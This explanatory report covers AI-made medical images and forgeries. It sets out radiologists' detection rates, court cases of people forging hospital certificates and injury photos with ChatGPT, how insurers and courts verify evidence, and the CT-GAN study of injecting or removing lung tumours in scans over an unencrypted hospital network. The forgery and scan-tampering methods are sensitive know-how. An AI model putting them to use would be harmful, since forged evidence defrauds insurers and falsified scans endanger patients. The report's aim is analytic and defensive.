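Wang and colleagues showed each radiologist the image-conditioned fakes that the radiologist had missed, this time next to their real counterparts, and asked which image in each pair was synthetic. The radiologists picked the fake in 79.1% of pairs with an OpenAI image and 84.4% of pairs with a Google one.

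These figures are not directly comparable with the 30.2% and 37.8% from the first test. Guessing would get half the pairs right. The question is also easier, because a radiologist with a faint doubt about a single X-ray will probably call it real, but the same doubt is enough to choose between two. Even so, the score was far above 50% on fakes that the same radiologist had already missed once. The images did contain visible faults, which the radiologists had overlooked or had not considered serious enough.

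Here the most experienced radiologist did best on the OpenAI pairs, at 98.4%, and the least experienced did worst, at 61.3%. But on the Google pairs, the radiologist with four years of experience beat the one with 13. Four people are too few to overturn the larger experiments described above, in which experience made no difference. *When expertise fails* (2026) reports the opposite pattern among 31 dermatologists. Trainees spotted a generated picture of a skin condition more often than senior doctors did, but the test included only one fake.

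A comparison does not always help either. *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025) describes a similar test on images from specialised generators, in which radiologists could decline to choose. They declined about 42% of the time, and when they did choose, they were right in 50.4% of cases, which is no better than chance.

The amount of detail in an image also affects how well radiologists can spot a fake. In *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation*, from 2021, radiologists could not tell real chest X-rays from a GAN's at 128 by 128 pixels, but reached 71% accuracy at 512 by 512. Wang's radiologists saw real X-rays exported as JPGs and cropped to squares. They might have caught more fakes on a hospital workstation, with the original files and the usual controls for contrast and magnification, but the cropped JPGs are similar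 to what an insurer receives.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an insurer rarely has a suitable real image for comparison. The obvious candidate is an earlier X-ray of the claimant, but this would be a different test from theirs, which paired images of two different people. If the claimant had edited that earlier X-ray, the two images might match too well, since nobody stands and breathes in exactly the same way for two X-rays taken months apart. It is uncertain whether this would work in practice. Cooke and colleagues compared their edited X-rays with real follow-up X-rays of the same patients, and which of the two was closer to the original depended on the neural network used to measure similarity.

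### What a flag is worth

The error rates that Wang and colleagues measured can also be applied to the imaginary insurer who receives 10,000 X-rays, 100 of them fabricated.

With a sensitivity of 45.0%, the radiologists flag 45 of the 100 fakes. With a specificity of 92.4%, they also flag 7.6% of the 9,900 real X-rays, which is about 750. The positive predictive value is therefore

45 / (45 + 750) ≈ 5.7%

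Fewer than 6% of the flagged X-rays are fake. The rest belong to people who sent in a genuine X-ray. The radiologists also miss 55 of the 100 fakes. If all 100 were of the hardest kind in the experiment, made by gpt-image-2 from a real X-ray, the radiologists would catch only 30, and under 4% of the X-rays they flagged would be fake.

In the experiment itself, where 80% of the images were synthetic, 2,306 of the 2,403 flags were right, or 96%.

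The flags would be right more often if an insurer asked radiologists only about claims it already had other reasons to doubt. If 30% of the X-rays in those claims were fabricated, about 72% of the flags would be right. That may justify a call to the hospital that supposedly took the X-ray, but not an accusation, since more than a quarter of the flags would still be wrong.

Both error rates would probably change outside the experiment. Wang's radiologists knew they were looking for fakes, but they flagged only 38% of the images when 80% were fake, so they evidently did not realise how many there were. In ordinary work they would expect hardly any fakes, and would presumably flag even fewer images. The real X-rays also came from a single hospital. Radiologists there may be used to the images its machines produce, and could be more suspicious of genuine images from unfamiliar equipment.

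Improving specificity would help more here than improving sensitivity. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 7.6% to 1%, with the same sensitivity, would raise the share of correct flags in the 10,000 from under 6% to about 31%. Catching every fake, with the same false-alarm rate, would raise it only to about 12%.

### CT, MRI and ultrasound

General-purpose generators do much worse on some other kinds of scan, at least when they work from text. Reith, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2026), in *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education*, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro for CT and MRI images of children's heads, necks and spines, with five images from each system for each of 22 emergency scenarios. Eight paediatric radiologists, who knew that all the images were synthetic, judged which were accurate enough for teaching. A majority approved only 19 of the 220.

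GPT-5 accounted for 14 of the 19. Gemini often produced the wrong type of scan, and several of its pictures had rib-like bones around the child's brain. It was using Nano Banana Pro, Google's public name for gemini-3-pro-image-preview, the same model that could make a passable chest X-ray from text in Wang's experiment. Success with one kind of image is evidently a poor guide to success with another. A likely reason is that chest X-rays are among the most common medical images and brain scans of sick children are rare, but Google does not disclose enough about its training data to confirm this.

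The result is less reassuring than it seems, because an image that is too inaccurate for teaching can still fool someone who is not a radiologist. The failures were also uneven, and at least seven of the eight radiologists approved some of GPT-5's pictures of skull fractures and of bleeding between the skull and the brain. People file claims for these injuries, and a forged claim would need only one good picture.

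The CT images from Peng and colleagues were better. They used Nano Banana to make abdominal slices, half with kidney stones, and a specialist scored 100 of them for plausibility from 1 to 5, where 5 meant indistinguishable from a real scan. The normal slices averaged 4.92 and those with stones averaged 3.40. The specialist complained that some of the stones were too round or looked fake. Here, too, the generator produced less convincing disease than anatomy, but the fault was fairly easy to correct. When the researchers gave the generator the specialist's comments on ten of the weaker images as instructions, the average score of those ten rose from 3.10 to 4.30.

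Neither experiment tested whether blinded radiologists could tell edited CT or MRI scans from real ones. The closest test for MRI used a specialised model. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* describes a GAN that converts one type of MRI image of a patient into another. Two experienced neuroradiologists looked at 75 real and 75 synthetic images and could not tell them apart. One flagged 17% of the synthetic images and 20% of the real ones, and the other flagged 20% and 16%. The model started from a real scan, as the generators did for Wang's image-conditioned X-rays, but here the scan was of the same patient. It is not known whether a general-purpose generator could match this model, though the low scores for brain MRI in *Med-Banana* suggest that in 2026 it could not do so reliably.

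Nano Banana also had trouble with Doppler ultrasound of the carotid artery in the neck. These scans combine a picture of the artery, a coloured map of the blood flow and a graph of the blood's speed. Blood should speed up where the artery narrows, and all three parts should agree. Nano Banana could imitate each part, but Peng and colleagues found that the parts often contradicted one another. For example, a narrowing in the picture might not come with the right change in the flow or the speed. An expert gave these images an average of 3.47 out of 5, the lowest for any type of ultrasound image in the study.

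Doctors can check for that kind of contradiction without relying on texture or grain, so the check may still work after the next update to the generator. They can make far fewer such checks on a single chest X-ray.

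## Forged medical evidence in insurance and compensation cases

Police and courts have dealt with several people who used AI to forge medical evidence. The forgers altered hospital certificates and bills, or made photographs of injury and illness. None of the known cases involved X-rays, CT scans or ultrasound. The people deceived were claims staff, an employer and a restaurant manager, who had no training in radiology and often no reason to look closely.

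### Eleven payouts in Busan

In December 2025, the Busan District Court in South Korea sentenced a man in his twenties to two years in prison for insurance fraud in the most lucrative of these cases. He collected 150 million won (about $100,000) in 11 payouts over roughly a year from July 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Created Medical Certificates with ChatGPT and Demanded Insurance Payouts*.

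He photographed a real certificate of his treatment from a Busan hospital, uploaded the picture to ChatGPT and asked it to show a longer hospital stay. The new file described an admission for repeated fainting and dizziness. He used a similar method to collect money for an acquaintance who had supposedly been hurt playing football.

Forging these documents was much like editing a real X-ray to show a disease, because the hospital's layout and most of the wording already existed and ChatGPT had to generate little. The fraud began months before OpenAI built its new image generator into GPT-4o in 2025, so the earliest forgeries apparently succeeded with weaker tools than the ones that later fooled radiologists.

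The payouts on the altered certificates averaged nearly 14 million won, or more than $9,000. The Asia Business Daily does not report how the insurers discovered the fraud. The judge called the conduct serious and noted that the man had reached no settlement with the insurers.

In *Insurance Agent Continues Fraudulent Activities While on Trial for Insurance Fraud*, Yoo describes an older case, in which an agent in Seoul collected about 155 million won with false papers for 56 hospital stays, the first of them in 2016. The agent was also sentenced to two years, and Yoo mentions no AI. The case suggests that someone who knew the insurance business could already make this much from forged hospital papers, so ChatGPT probably matters most for people without that knowledge.

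In a second Busan case, which did not involve insurance, a man in his twenties forged 41 medical certificates with ChatGPT while doing compulsory service at a district office. He used them to take about 50 days of sick leave between July 2025 and March 2026. The court sentenced him to eight months in prison, suspended for two years, as 이 (2026) reports in *AI로 진단서 위조해 복무 이탈, 사회복무요원 집유*.

### Four restaurants in Shanghai

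In December 2025, the manager of a barbecue restaurant in Shanghai told police that a customer had tricked him. The customer had claimed that a meal made him ill, shown a hospital record and a medical invoice, and demanded 2,000 yuan (under $300). He had threatened to complain to the authorities and expose the restaurant if it refused. The manager had paid to avoid trouble, then heard from others in the trade about similar demands.

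Police first checked on the other people who had eaten at the restaurant that day and found that none had been ill. They then noticed a blurred stamp, inconsistent print and a suspiciously detailed cause of illness in the papers. The hospital confirmed it had no record of the man. He confessed when police summoned him in January 2026, according to Huanqiu's *上海一男子假装“吃坏肚子”并用AI伪造证明,向多家餐厅恶意索赔* (2026), which relays the police account.

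He got the idea from a post by someone who had won compensation with a certificate for acute gastroenteritis. He obtained a picture of another patient's record and used AI software, which the police did not name, to change the name, dates and amounts. He also added a diagnosis of bacterial infection from eating beef. He needed this diagnosis to hold the restaurant responsible, but it also helped expose him, because a doctor who diagnoses a gut infection in one visit can seldom tell which meal caused it.

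孙 and 朱 (2026), in *离谱!事发上海,男子用AI伪造呕吐物、病历等,向多家餐厅恶意索赔*, report that a man in Shanghai who used AI to forge medical records for compensation claims against several restaurants also generated photographs, including one of vomit. He sent forged material to the market regulator and a consumer hotline to pressure the restaurants.

Two of his four attempts succeeded, bringing him a total of 2,500 yuan (about $350). On 25 February 2026, police were holding him to account for suspected extortion and still investigating, and no verdict is known. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, also lists the case in its database of AI incidents, but its entry, *Man Uses AI to Forge Medical Documents for Restaurant Extortion in Shanghai*, is a machine-written summary of news coverage and adds no new evidence.

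Shanghai's authorities evidently regard such claims as a wider problem. The market regulator's reply to a city legislator, *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* (上海市市场监督管理局, 2026), cites guidelines that eight city bodies issued in October 2025 against people who make a business of compensation claims. The guidelines count invented facts as a sign of such a claim. The regulator also mentions work with shopping platforms on software that recognises malicious claims.

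### A nail salon in Changwon

In the third case, the attempt failed almost at once. On 26 December 2025 a customer paid for a 130,000-won treatment at a nail salon in Changwon, South Korea. About four hours later she sent the owner a photograph of badly swollen fingers. She then sent a prescription and a medical certificate, and demanded a refund and medical expenses of just over 400,000 won, or about $275.

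The owner read the certificate, found a diagnosis of muscle pain and an inflamed stomach and duodenum, and asked for one that concerned the hand. The customer only repeated that she would claim damages, so the owner went to the hospital, which confirmed that the certificate was forged. The customer then told police that she had needed money and manipulated all the photographs with AI. Han (2026), in *Hand over 400,000 won*, reports that police booked her for fraud and forgery of private documents. No court outcome is known.

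Han does not name the software or say that AI produced the certificate. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Injury Used in Attempted Nail Salon Fraud in South Korea* attributes both the photographs and the documents to ChatGPT. It probably describes the same incident, but it is another machine-written summary. The evidence that ChatGPT was used is therefore weaker here than in the Busan case, where a court convicted the man of using it.

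The picture of the fingers is the closest thing in these cases to a fabricated medical image, because it purported to show a patient's body and the customer offered it as proof of an injury. However, the owner could have asked to see the fingers herself, which would not be possible with a broken bone.

The Shanghai and Changwon investigations did not use AI detection. The restaurant manager exchanged information with his competitors, the salon owner read the diagnosis, and in both cases the hospital confirmed the forgery.

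### Why no case with a scan has surfaced

Searches in English and Chinese found no case that depended on a generated X-ray or CT scan, and a search in Chinese found none that depended on a generated ultrasound image. These searches could easily have missed a case reported only in the Korean press, and they could not cover insurers' private files or confidential settlements. Even so, the lack of a clear public example is striking given the experiments on radiologists and the repeated warnings of insurance fraud.

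The simplest explanation is that a fraudster rarely needs a scan. Outlook Money's *Mumbai Doctor Held In Alleged Fake Health Insurance Claim Case*, which covers an arrest in which AI is not known to have been used, lists the documents that support a health claim: discharge summaries, operation notes, diagnostic reports, prescriptions, pharmacy bills and hospital invoices. The diagnostic report is normally the radiologist's written account of the scan. Someone who can forge that report may never have to produce the scan itself, and text is easier to fake convincingly than an image of a fractured wrist.

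Some insurance frauds involve a real injury and a lie about its cause, so faking an injury would not help. *Woman agrees to collude with boyfriend against insurance after bone injury*, a Roya News article, describes a man in Sichuan who jumped on his girlfriend's back as a joke and fractured a bone in her chest. Faced with the medical costs, the couple staged a car accident to claim on insurance. Any X-ray of her injury would have been authentic, and X-rays seldom show what caused an injury.

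Forged scans may also exist and go unnoticed. The Busan man's altered certificates led to 11 payouts, and the district office received 41 forgeries over about nine months. The Changwon certificate failed because the diagnosis concerned the wrong part of the body. The forgeries people learn about are mostly careless ones, so they are poor evidence that all forgeries are crude. An insurer would have little reason to question a good fake X-ray that matched the rest of the claim.

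The fraud could be rare so far. Consumer products have been able to produce convincing X-rays only since 2025, and criminal cases are slow. In the Busan case, 17 months passed between the start of the fraud and the sentence. On that timetable, someone who started forging X-rays in April 2025, when Tordjman's experiment began, would have been sentenced in about September 2026.

The best-supported explanation is that forgers do not need scans, since every documented forger managed without one. This also implies that the risk depends on insurers' rules. If insurers respond to forged certificates by asking claimants for X-rays, they will create demand for forged X-rays.

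### Checking a claim

In many health systems the hospital bills the insurer, and the patient submits nothing. In others, or for policies that pay a fixed sum for an illness or a hospital stay, the patient submits the documents. The insurer checks that the policy covers the person and the treatment, and that the dates, diagnosis and bills agree. It pays most small claims at that point. Staff examine the rest more closely, for example because the sum is large, the policy is new or the same person has claimed several times.

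The scan usually becomes part of the claim at this later stage, if at all. A claims handler who doubts that an injury is as serious as the claimant says can ask for the images and have a doctor read them, or have an independent doctor examine the claimant. These checks are more common for accident injuries, where the payment depends on how badly someone was hurt, than for ordinary medical bills.

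Fraudsters can often bill American health insurers for an X-ray that never took place without faking the image, because the insurers have little clinical information to check. *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single claim often passes through five to seven systems, many of them unconnected, before the insurer decides on it. Fraud-detection software typically uses billing data without the patient's medical records. Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people, must also pay within a fixed time and often has to recover improper payments afterwards.

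When an insurer does want to see a scan, who sends it matters more than how it looks. A claimant can alter any file before sending it, including a DICOM file. A scan sent by the hospital comes from an archive that the claimant normally cannot alter. Hospital staff can also confirm that the patient attended, that a doctor ordered the examination, and that the radiologist's report and the bill match it. A forger would have to plant consistent entries in several hospital systems or recruit someone who works there.

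The Asia Business Daily's *Change the coffee price to 6,300 won* reports that a forged document is hard to recognise unless the issuing institution checks an issue number or authentication code. The insurer should look up the hospital's contact details independently, since a forger can change the telephone number on a certificate as easily as the dates. The insurer usually also needs the patient's consent, and the hospital needs time to answer. That effort and delay are reasonable for a $9,000 claim but perhaps not for a $90 one. If signed scans became common, the insurer could check a file no matter who sent it.

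Checking a document with the hospital that issued it does not protect an insurer if the hospital is involved in the fraud. In October 2026 police in Gwangju, South Korea, referred 114 people to prosecutors over a scheme at a hospital of traditional Korean medicine. Five were connected with the hospital and 109 had posed as patients. The hospital had issued false certificates of admission and discharge, and the group had obtained about 600 million won, according to 서울신문's *‘허위 입원’ 보험금 6억 원 편취…한방병원 관계자 등 114명 송치* (2026). If an insurer had telephoned, the hospital might well have said that every certificate was genuine. Dishonest providers are more than a marginal exception, since Amador Medina and colleagues note that providers and organised criminals account for most documented losses to healthcare fraud in the United States.

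An honest official can also certify something false. 김 (2026), in *허위로 장기요양등급 판정받아 보험금 15억 원 뜯은 16명 검거*, reports that police in Busan caught 16 people in a scheme that used feigned cognitive decline to obtain official long-term care grades. They had received about 1.5 billion won from insurers, ten times what the man with ChatGPT collected. Checking the grades with the issuing authority would not have exposed the fraud, because the authority had in fact issued them.

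Insurers can also use checks developed for claims on damaged cars and houses. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm briefing, suggests requesting original files and photographs from several angles, and inspecting damage by live video or in person. Live video would have worked well for the swollen fingers. For a fracture, the nearest equivalent is a new examination, which costs more and, if it involves an X-ray, exposes the claimant to radiation. Debevoise also warns insurers not to delay or wrongly deny legitimate claims while checking for fraud. This warning is important for scans because radiologists flag many genuine X-rays as fake.

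### Disputed scans in court

Scans matter more in an injury lawsuit, where the two sides often disagree about how serious the injury is and each may hire a doctor to read the images.

American federal courts set a low threshold for admitting medical images. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers an X-ray must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they claim. The radiographer or treating doctor can testify to that, or the hospital can certify its records in writing. The jury then decides what to believe. The rule focuses on where the image came from, which is sensible because an image's appearance now proves little.

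An opponent who suspects a forgery can demand the original file and related records, and question the doctor who supposedly ordered the scan. With good cause, the opponent can also ask the court to order a new medical examination. A new X-ray may show a healed break, or bones shaped differently from those in the suspect image. It would expose a wholly generated image more readily than an edited X-ray of the claimant, because most of the anatomy in the edited one would match.

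The judges and lawyers who draft the federal rules of evidence have considered a stricter test for suspected AI fakes. Under a draft Rule 901(c), which they held in reserve in 2025, the person challenging an item would first need evidence that could support a finding that generative AI fabricated it. The person offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The first step could be difficult if the X-ray is a convincing fake. The experiments show why a radiologist's impression that the bones look too smooth is weak evidence, but a letter from the hospital saying that it never examined the claimant is strong evidence.

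In August 2025 the federal judiciary published another proposal, Rule 707, for public comment. It would apply the standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The rule could cover a diagnostic program's reading of a real scan, but it is not aimed at a generated scan that a claimant passes off as real.

Forged documents have already misled courts elsewhere. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Man accused of fraud arrested after prosecutors find he allegedly submitted falsified documents* reports that a 27-year-old man in Busan, accused of taking about 320 million won from investors, used AI to make a medical licence and statements of cryptocurrency holdings. He also produced a bank certificate for about 900 million won when his account held 23 won, and deceived the judge deciding whether to detain him. Prosecutors discovered the forgery on further investigation.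 이데일리's *잔고 23원→9억원 AI 위조…판사 속인 20대 '징역 7년'* (2026) reports that he was sentenced in November 2026 to seven years in prison, more than prosecutors had requested.

In a more alarming case from Daegu, someone in their twenties used AI-altered chat messages and false testimony to make a victim look like a false accuser, and the victim ended up on trial. The trial prosecutor rechecked the investigation records, found the manipulation and dropped the charge, according to 서울신문's *AI로 만든 ‘가짜 카톡’에 피해자가 피고인으로… 억울함 풀어준 검사* (2026). Neither case involved a scan, but both show that a court can accept a convincing forgery until someone looks beyond it, and a judge is no better equipped to assess an X-ray than a bank statement.

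Deepfakes also give dishonest claimants a new excuse. A British claimant who had submitted a forged Los Angeles police report, a false collision form and altered bank statements blamed deepfakes, according to Insurance Business' *'It was deepfakes setting me up' claims insurance scammer*. He later pleaded guilty, and in April 2025 Leeds Crown Court gave him a suspended two-year sentence and ordered him to repay £59,987. Doubt about what is real can also harm honest claimants. Sarah Durkin, director of investigations at the British claims firm Woodgate & Clark, worries that people now dismiss genuine footage as AI (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*). An injured person with a real but unusual X-ray could face a similar accusation.

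### Figures on AI-assisted fraud

No one has published a count of insurance claims that rely on fabricated scans. The large figures that circulate cover much broader categories, and most come from companies with a stake in the subject.

The British insurer Aviva detected £233 million of bogus claims in 2025. OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), also machine-written, links this total to fake accident scenes and documents but gives no figure for the share of claims that involved AI. The total covers only fraud that Aviva caught, so it can rise because fraud increased or because detection improved. Aviva uses its own AI systems against fraud, and a high total makes them look effective.

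Amador Medina and colleagues repeat much larger figures from data security vendors, which sell protection against deepfake fraud. Such fraud supposedly rose by more than 700% worldwide between early 2024 and early 2025, and by 1,100% in North America. Such percentages can also start from a very small base, since a rise from 10 cases to 80 is a 700% increase. Even if the figures are right, they cover deepfakes in general and don't measure forged scans.

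Warnings about medical records come largely from the insurance trade. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) points out that a language model can now write the documentation for a procedure that never happened. *AI-Generated Medical Records* (Caranante, 2026), published on the blog of a company that provides services to claims teams, lists manipulated diagnostic images among the dangers and recommends verification. *How AI is changing insurance fraud and the ways investigators catch it* (Durkin, 2026) argues for forensic expertise, which Durkin's firm sells. They may all be right, and investigators do see claims that the public does not, but these warnings don't establish how many cases there are.

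Evidence for fraud with other kinds of image is better, though also patchy. *Accidents that never happened* (Gaweda, van Es and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consultancy Milliman, describes motor insurers as particularly exposed to generated accident photographs. In Food Safety News' *AI being used to file fake food complaints, says Food Alert* (2026), a British food safety company reports doctored pictures of mould, undercooked meat and foreign objects in meals, much as in the Shanghai case. In March 2026 police in Cicero, New York, arrested a man who wanted them to pay for ice damage to his car. According to *Man Accused of Using AI to Try to Scam N.Y. Police Department* (2026), the car was undamaged and his photograph still carried a Meta AI watermark.

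Anyone can photograph a dented car or a mouldy meal, and customers routinely send such photos to insurers and restaurants, which expect them. Forged photos therefore fit into an existing process. Few insurers ask for X-rays in the same way, so it is risky to estimate how common forged scans are from the growth in fake car damage.

The American healthcare cases that Amador Medina and colleagues describe involved uses of AI other than forging medical images. In a federal crackdown in 2025, investigators found that foreign criminals had used AI to generate recordings of Medicare patients apparently giving consent. In August 2025 the Justice Department announced action against Troy Health, which had used an AI platform to enrol more than 300 Medicare beneficiaries in a single day without their knowledge. These schemes gave access to payments for many patients at once, whereas a forged X-ray supports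 only one person's claim.

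## Altered CT scans in a hospital network

An insurer who doubts a scan can ask the hospital for the original, but that helps only if nobody has changed the hospital's copy. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed that software could add lung cancer to a CT scan or remove it, and that radiologists nearly always accepted the result. The experiment used weaker technology than today's image generators, but researchers still build on its method and scans.

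### Filling in a small piece of lung

A CT scan of the lungs can contain over 157 million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. No GAN of the time could generate an image that large, so Mirsky and colleagues changed only small cubes within each scan. They focused on lung nodules, small round masses of tissue. Most nodules under 8 millimetres across are harmless, but a larger one may be cancer.

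The researchers trained two GANs on pieces of lung from a public collection of 888 scans. The software blanked out the middle of each piece, and the GAN learned to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One GAN was trained only on pieces with a large nodule in the middle, so it learned to fill any gap with a nodule. The other was trained only on pieces with tiny, harmless nodules, so it learned to fill the gap with healthy-looking lung.

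To alter a patient's scan, the software cuts out a cube, has one of the GANs redraw its centre, and puts the cube back. *M3Dsynth* (Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023), which later adopted the approach, reports that the redrawn part measures 16 millimetres on each side, or about four cubic centimetres. The rest of the scan is unchanged, including the ribs, the blood vessels and the scanner's characteristic grain. Any faults a radiologist could find are therefore limited to one or a few small spots among hundreds of slices, whereas a wholly generated X-ray could have them anywhere.

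To be convincing, a fake tumour had to match the surrounding tissue. For comparison, Mirsky and colleagues used software to paste images of real tumours into ten healthy scans, and mixed these with ten scans of real cancer patients. A radiologist identified all ten forgeries but also called three of the real scans fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways, and their grain did not match the lung around them.

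### One hospital's network

With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could access its scans. They intercepted a CT scan on its way from the scanner to the archive and could read it because the hospital's systems had not effectively encrypted it. The scan was of a medical dummy, so the test put no patient's diagnosis at risk.

The researchers told the hospital and its PACS supplier about the weaknesses. The supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, replied that encryption inside hospitals was "not common practice". In *Hospital viruses*, a newspaper article reposted by Ben-Gurion University, Mirsky explains that hospitals are careful with scans they share outside, where strict privacy rules apply, but less careful with scans inside their own systems.

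The test involved only one hospital, so it shows that such an interception is possible but not how many hospitals are vulnerable to it. In a separate test, the radiologists read altered scans from the public collection. Nobody carried out the whole attack, from the scanner to a wrong diagnosis, in a working hospital.

### Three radiologists and 100 scans

The three radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience. They first diagnosed 80 complete scans, spending about ten minutes on each, without knowing the purpose of the experiment or that anyone had altered the images. The table shows how many wrong diagnoses were made by the radiologists and by a program that had won a $1 million lung cancer detection competition in 2017.

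| Scans | Radiologists wrong | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 readings | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 81 of 90 readings | 26 of 30 |
| 10 real, with cancer | 1 of 30 readings | 0 of 10 |
| 10 real, without cancer | 0 of 30 readings | 0 of 10 |

The radiologists were almost perfect on the real scans, so the tampering caused their errors on the altered ones. Only one of them mentioned anything odd, some noise where the software had removed a tumour. Using a diagnostic program as a second opinion would give a hospital little protection, because the program would analyse the same false image and usually make the same mistake as the radiologists.

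These counts come from the paper's table of results, but its text reports slightly stronger results. The text gives 94% for removed cancers, where the table implies 90%. According to the text, every altered scan also deceived the program, but the table shows that the program still found cancer in four of them.

The radiologists then learned about the attack and examined 20 more scans, five of each kind. The added cancers still deceived them in 60% of readings (9 of 15) and the removals in 87% (13 of 15). The paper also reports 70% and 90% for the same test, which are the averages you get by counting the program as a fourth reader that was always wrong. The 60% and 87% figures are therefore better for people.

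The warning therefore helped somewhat with added cancers and hardly at all with removed ones. This makes sense because a suspicious radiologist can examine a false tumour closely, but a removal leaves only what looks like ordinary lung. One of the three noticed a pattern that revealed several of the added tumours. Even so, the group recognised additions with only 61% accuracy and removals with 39%, and had little confidence in its answers.

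Mirsky and colleagues seem too confident in arguing that more radiologists would probably not have changed the results. They cite the three radiologists' close agreement in their diagnoses, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. That agreement shows that the altered scans looked clearly cancerous or clearly healthy, but it is poor evidence of how many other radiologists would spot the tampering after a warning, and fifteen readings of each kind are too few to settle that.

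### Mammograms, X-rays and more CT scans

A few months earlier, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018), in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, had tried something similar with mammograms (breast X-rays). Their GAN redrew the whole image instead of a small part. At a very low resolution, the changes clearly affected only one of three radiologists. At a somewhat higher resolution, all three became worse at recognising cancer, but they also identified the altered images easily, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.97. They could recognise these images by a grid-like pattern, and by then they knew roughly what faults to expect. Real mammograms have about a hundred times as many pixels, and Becker and colleagues did not consider an attack imminent.

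Three years later, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, altered mammograms at a much higher resolution. They took 363 images that a diagnostic program had classified correctly, and the program misclassified 251 (69.1%) of the altered versions. It made errors on 42 of the 44 images where a cancer had been hidden and 209 of the 319 where one had been added. Five breast radiologists, whose only task was to say whether each image was real, identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes.

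Zhou and colleagues then showed the radiologists 100 real mammograms next to their altered versions to teach them the difference. Afterwards, two of the five radiologists were significantly worse at recognising real images. Training doctors to look for tampering could therefore lead to more false alarms.

In *Jekyll*, Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021) altered chest X-rays and photographs of the retina, aiming to keep each image recognisable as the same patient's. A program that identifies people from their X-rays matched about 95% of the altered X-rays to the right person. Three resident physicians, who did not know that the set contained fakes, looked at 50 X-rays altered to show an enlarged heart. At least two of the three saw the disease in 80% of them, which was not significantly different from the rate for real patients with the condition. The researchers had picked fakes that another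 program rated as clearly diseased, so the 80% figure applies to the more convincing fakes.

Zingarini and colleagues also altered lung CT scans, producing 8,577 with three generators, one of them a diffusion model. They mostly enlarged small nodules or shrank large ones, which is less conspicuous than creating or erasing a nodule. A diagnostic program then scored the former cancers about as it had scored harmless nodules, and vice versa. They did not test radiologists, so the main evidence on how radiologists judge complete altered CT scans is still the 2019 experiment, which tested three. In August 2026, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues were still using the scans from these two projects to test a new detector, in *HexMIL*.

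### What general-purpose editors change

Mirsky and colleagues needed scans on which radiologists had marked the nodules, a program for processing three-dimensional images, and 26 hours to train each GAN on a single graphics card. This was specialist work, though a good graduate student could have done it. Today, a person who wants to add pneumonia to a chest X-ray needs only the X-ray and a written request.

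Altering a whole CT scan is not yet this easy. In *MedForge*, Chen and colleagues used ten text-guided editors, including Google's and OpenAI's, to add or remove disease in 60,000 images. Each image was a single chest X-ray, brain MRI slice or photograph of the retina, and the researchers left CT for future work.

A tumour in a CT scan has to appear in one slice, widen over the next few and then shrink, all in the right place. An editor that handles each slice separately would probably draw a slightly different tumour each time. General-purpose editors also tend to redraw the whole picture, as Wang and colleagues' similarity scores for X-rays suggest, so the ribs and blood vessels could shift from slice to slice. A radiologist who scrolled through the scan or viewed it from the side would have a good chance of noticing these inconsistencies.

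Purpose-built models solved this problem in 2019, so it stops only people who lack the skill to use one. It doesn't protect X-rays at all. The main obstacle to tampering with an X-ray in a hospital archive is getting access to the hospital's systems.

That obstacle varies greatly between hospitals. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers that anyone could reach from the internet. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, by the security company Trend Micro, reports 3,627 counted in November and December 2025. The two counts may not be comparable, because Trend Micro took steps to exclude decoys and misidentified systems. A server reachable from the internet does not necessarily let a stranger change its scans. Still, there is no sign that hospitals have solved the problem.

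Employees are a risk even where the archive is not exposed, because many have legitimate access to it. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) concludes that hospitals have to secure the archive together with the rest of their computer systems. It reviews measures such as encrypted connections and digital signatures on scans.

The radiologist John Mongan is probably right that most intruders would find it easier to change the written reports than the scans. But any doctor who opens both a false report and the scan can see the mismatch. If the intruder alters the scan before the radiologist reads it, the radiologist writes an honest report that agrees with the false image.

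### From a false scan to wrong treatment

The radiologists in the 2019 experiment thought that about a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all needed some follow-up. Even without surgery, a false tumour could therefore harm a patient through months of worry and repeated scans.

*The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, an article from August 2026, describes how an intruder could cause a needless procedure. In its invented example, the intruder plants a chest X-ray with a 12-millimetre nodule in a hospital archive. The radiologist recommends a CT scan, and the patient has a biopsy that carries a 5% risk of a collapsed lung. The biopsy finds no cancer, and weeks later the hospital discovers the intrusion.

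A needless biopsy is less likely than the article implies, unless the intruder also alters later scans. Doctors normally use CT to guide the needle into the lung, and they watch those images at the scanner, before an intruder in the archive could alter them. A genuine scan would show no nodule to biopsy. The danger is greater in an emergency, because a surgeon who sees what looks like bleeding in the brain may operate within the hour based on one scan.

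A removed cancer is more worrying than an added one because a clear scan usually ends the investigation without a biopsy. The tumour then grows until it causes symptoms or the next scan shows it. In a lung screening programme, that scan may be a year later, by which time a curable cancer may have spread. Radiologists who had been warned about tampering also found removals the hardest alterations to recognise.

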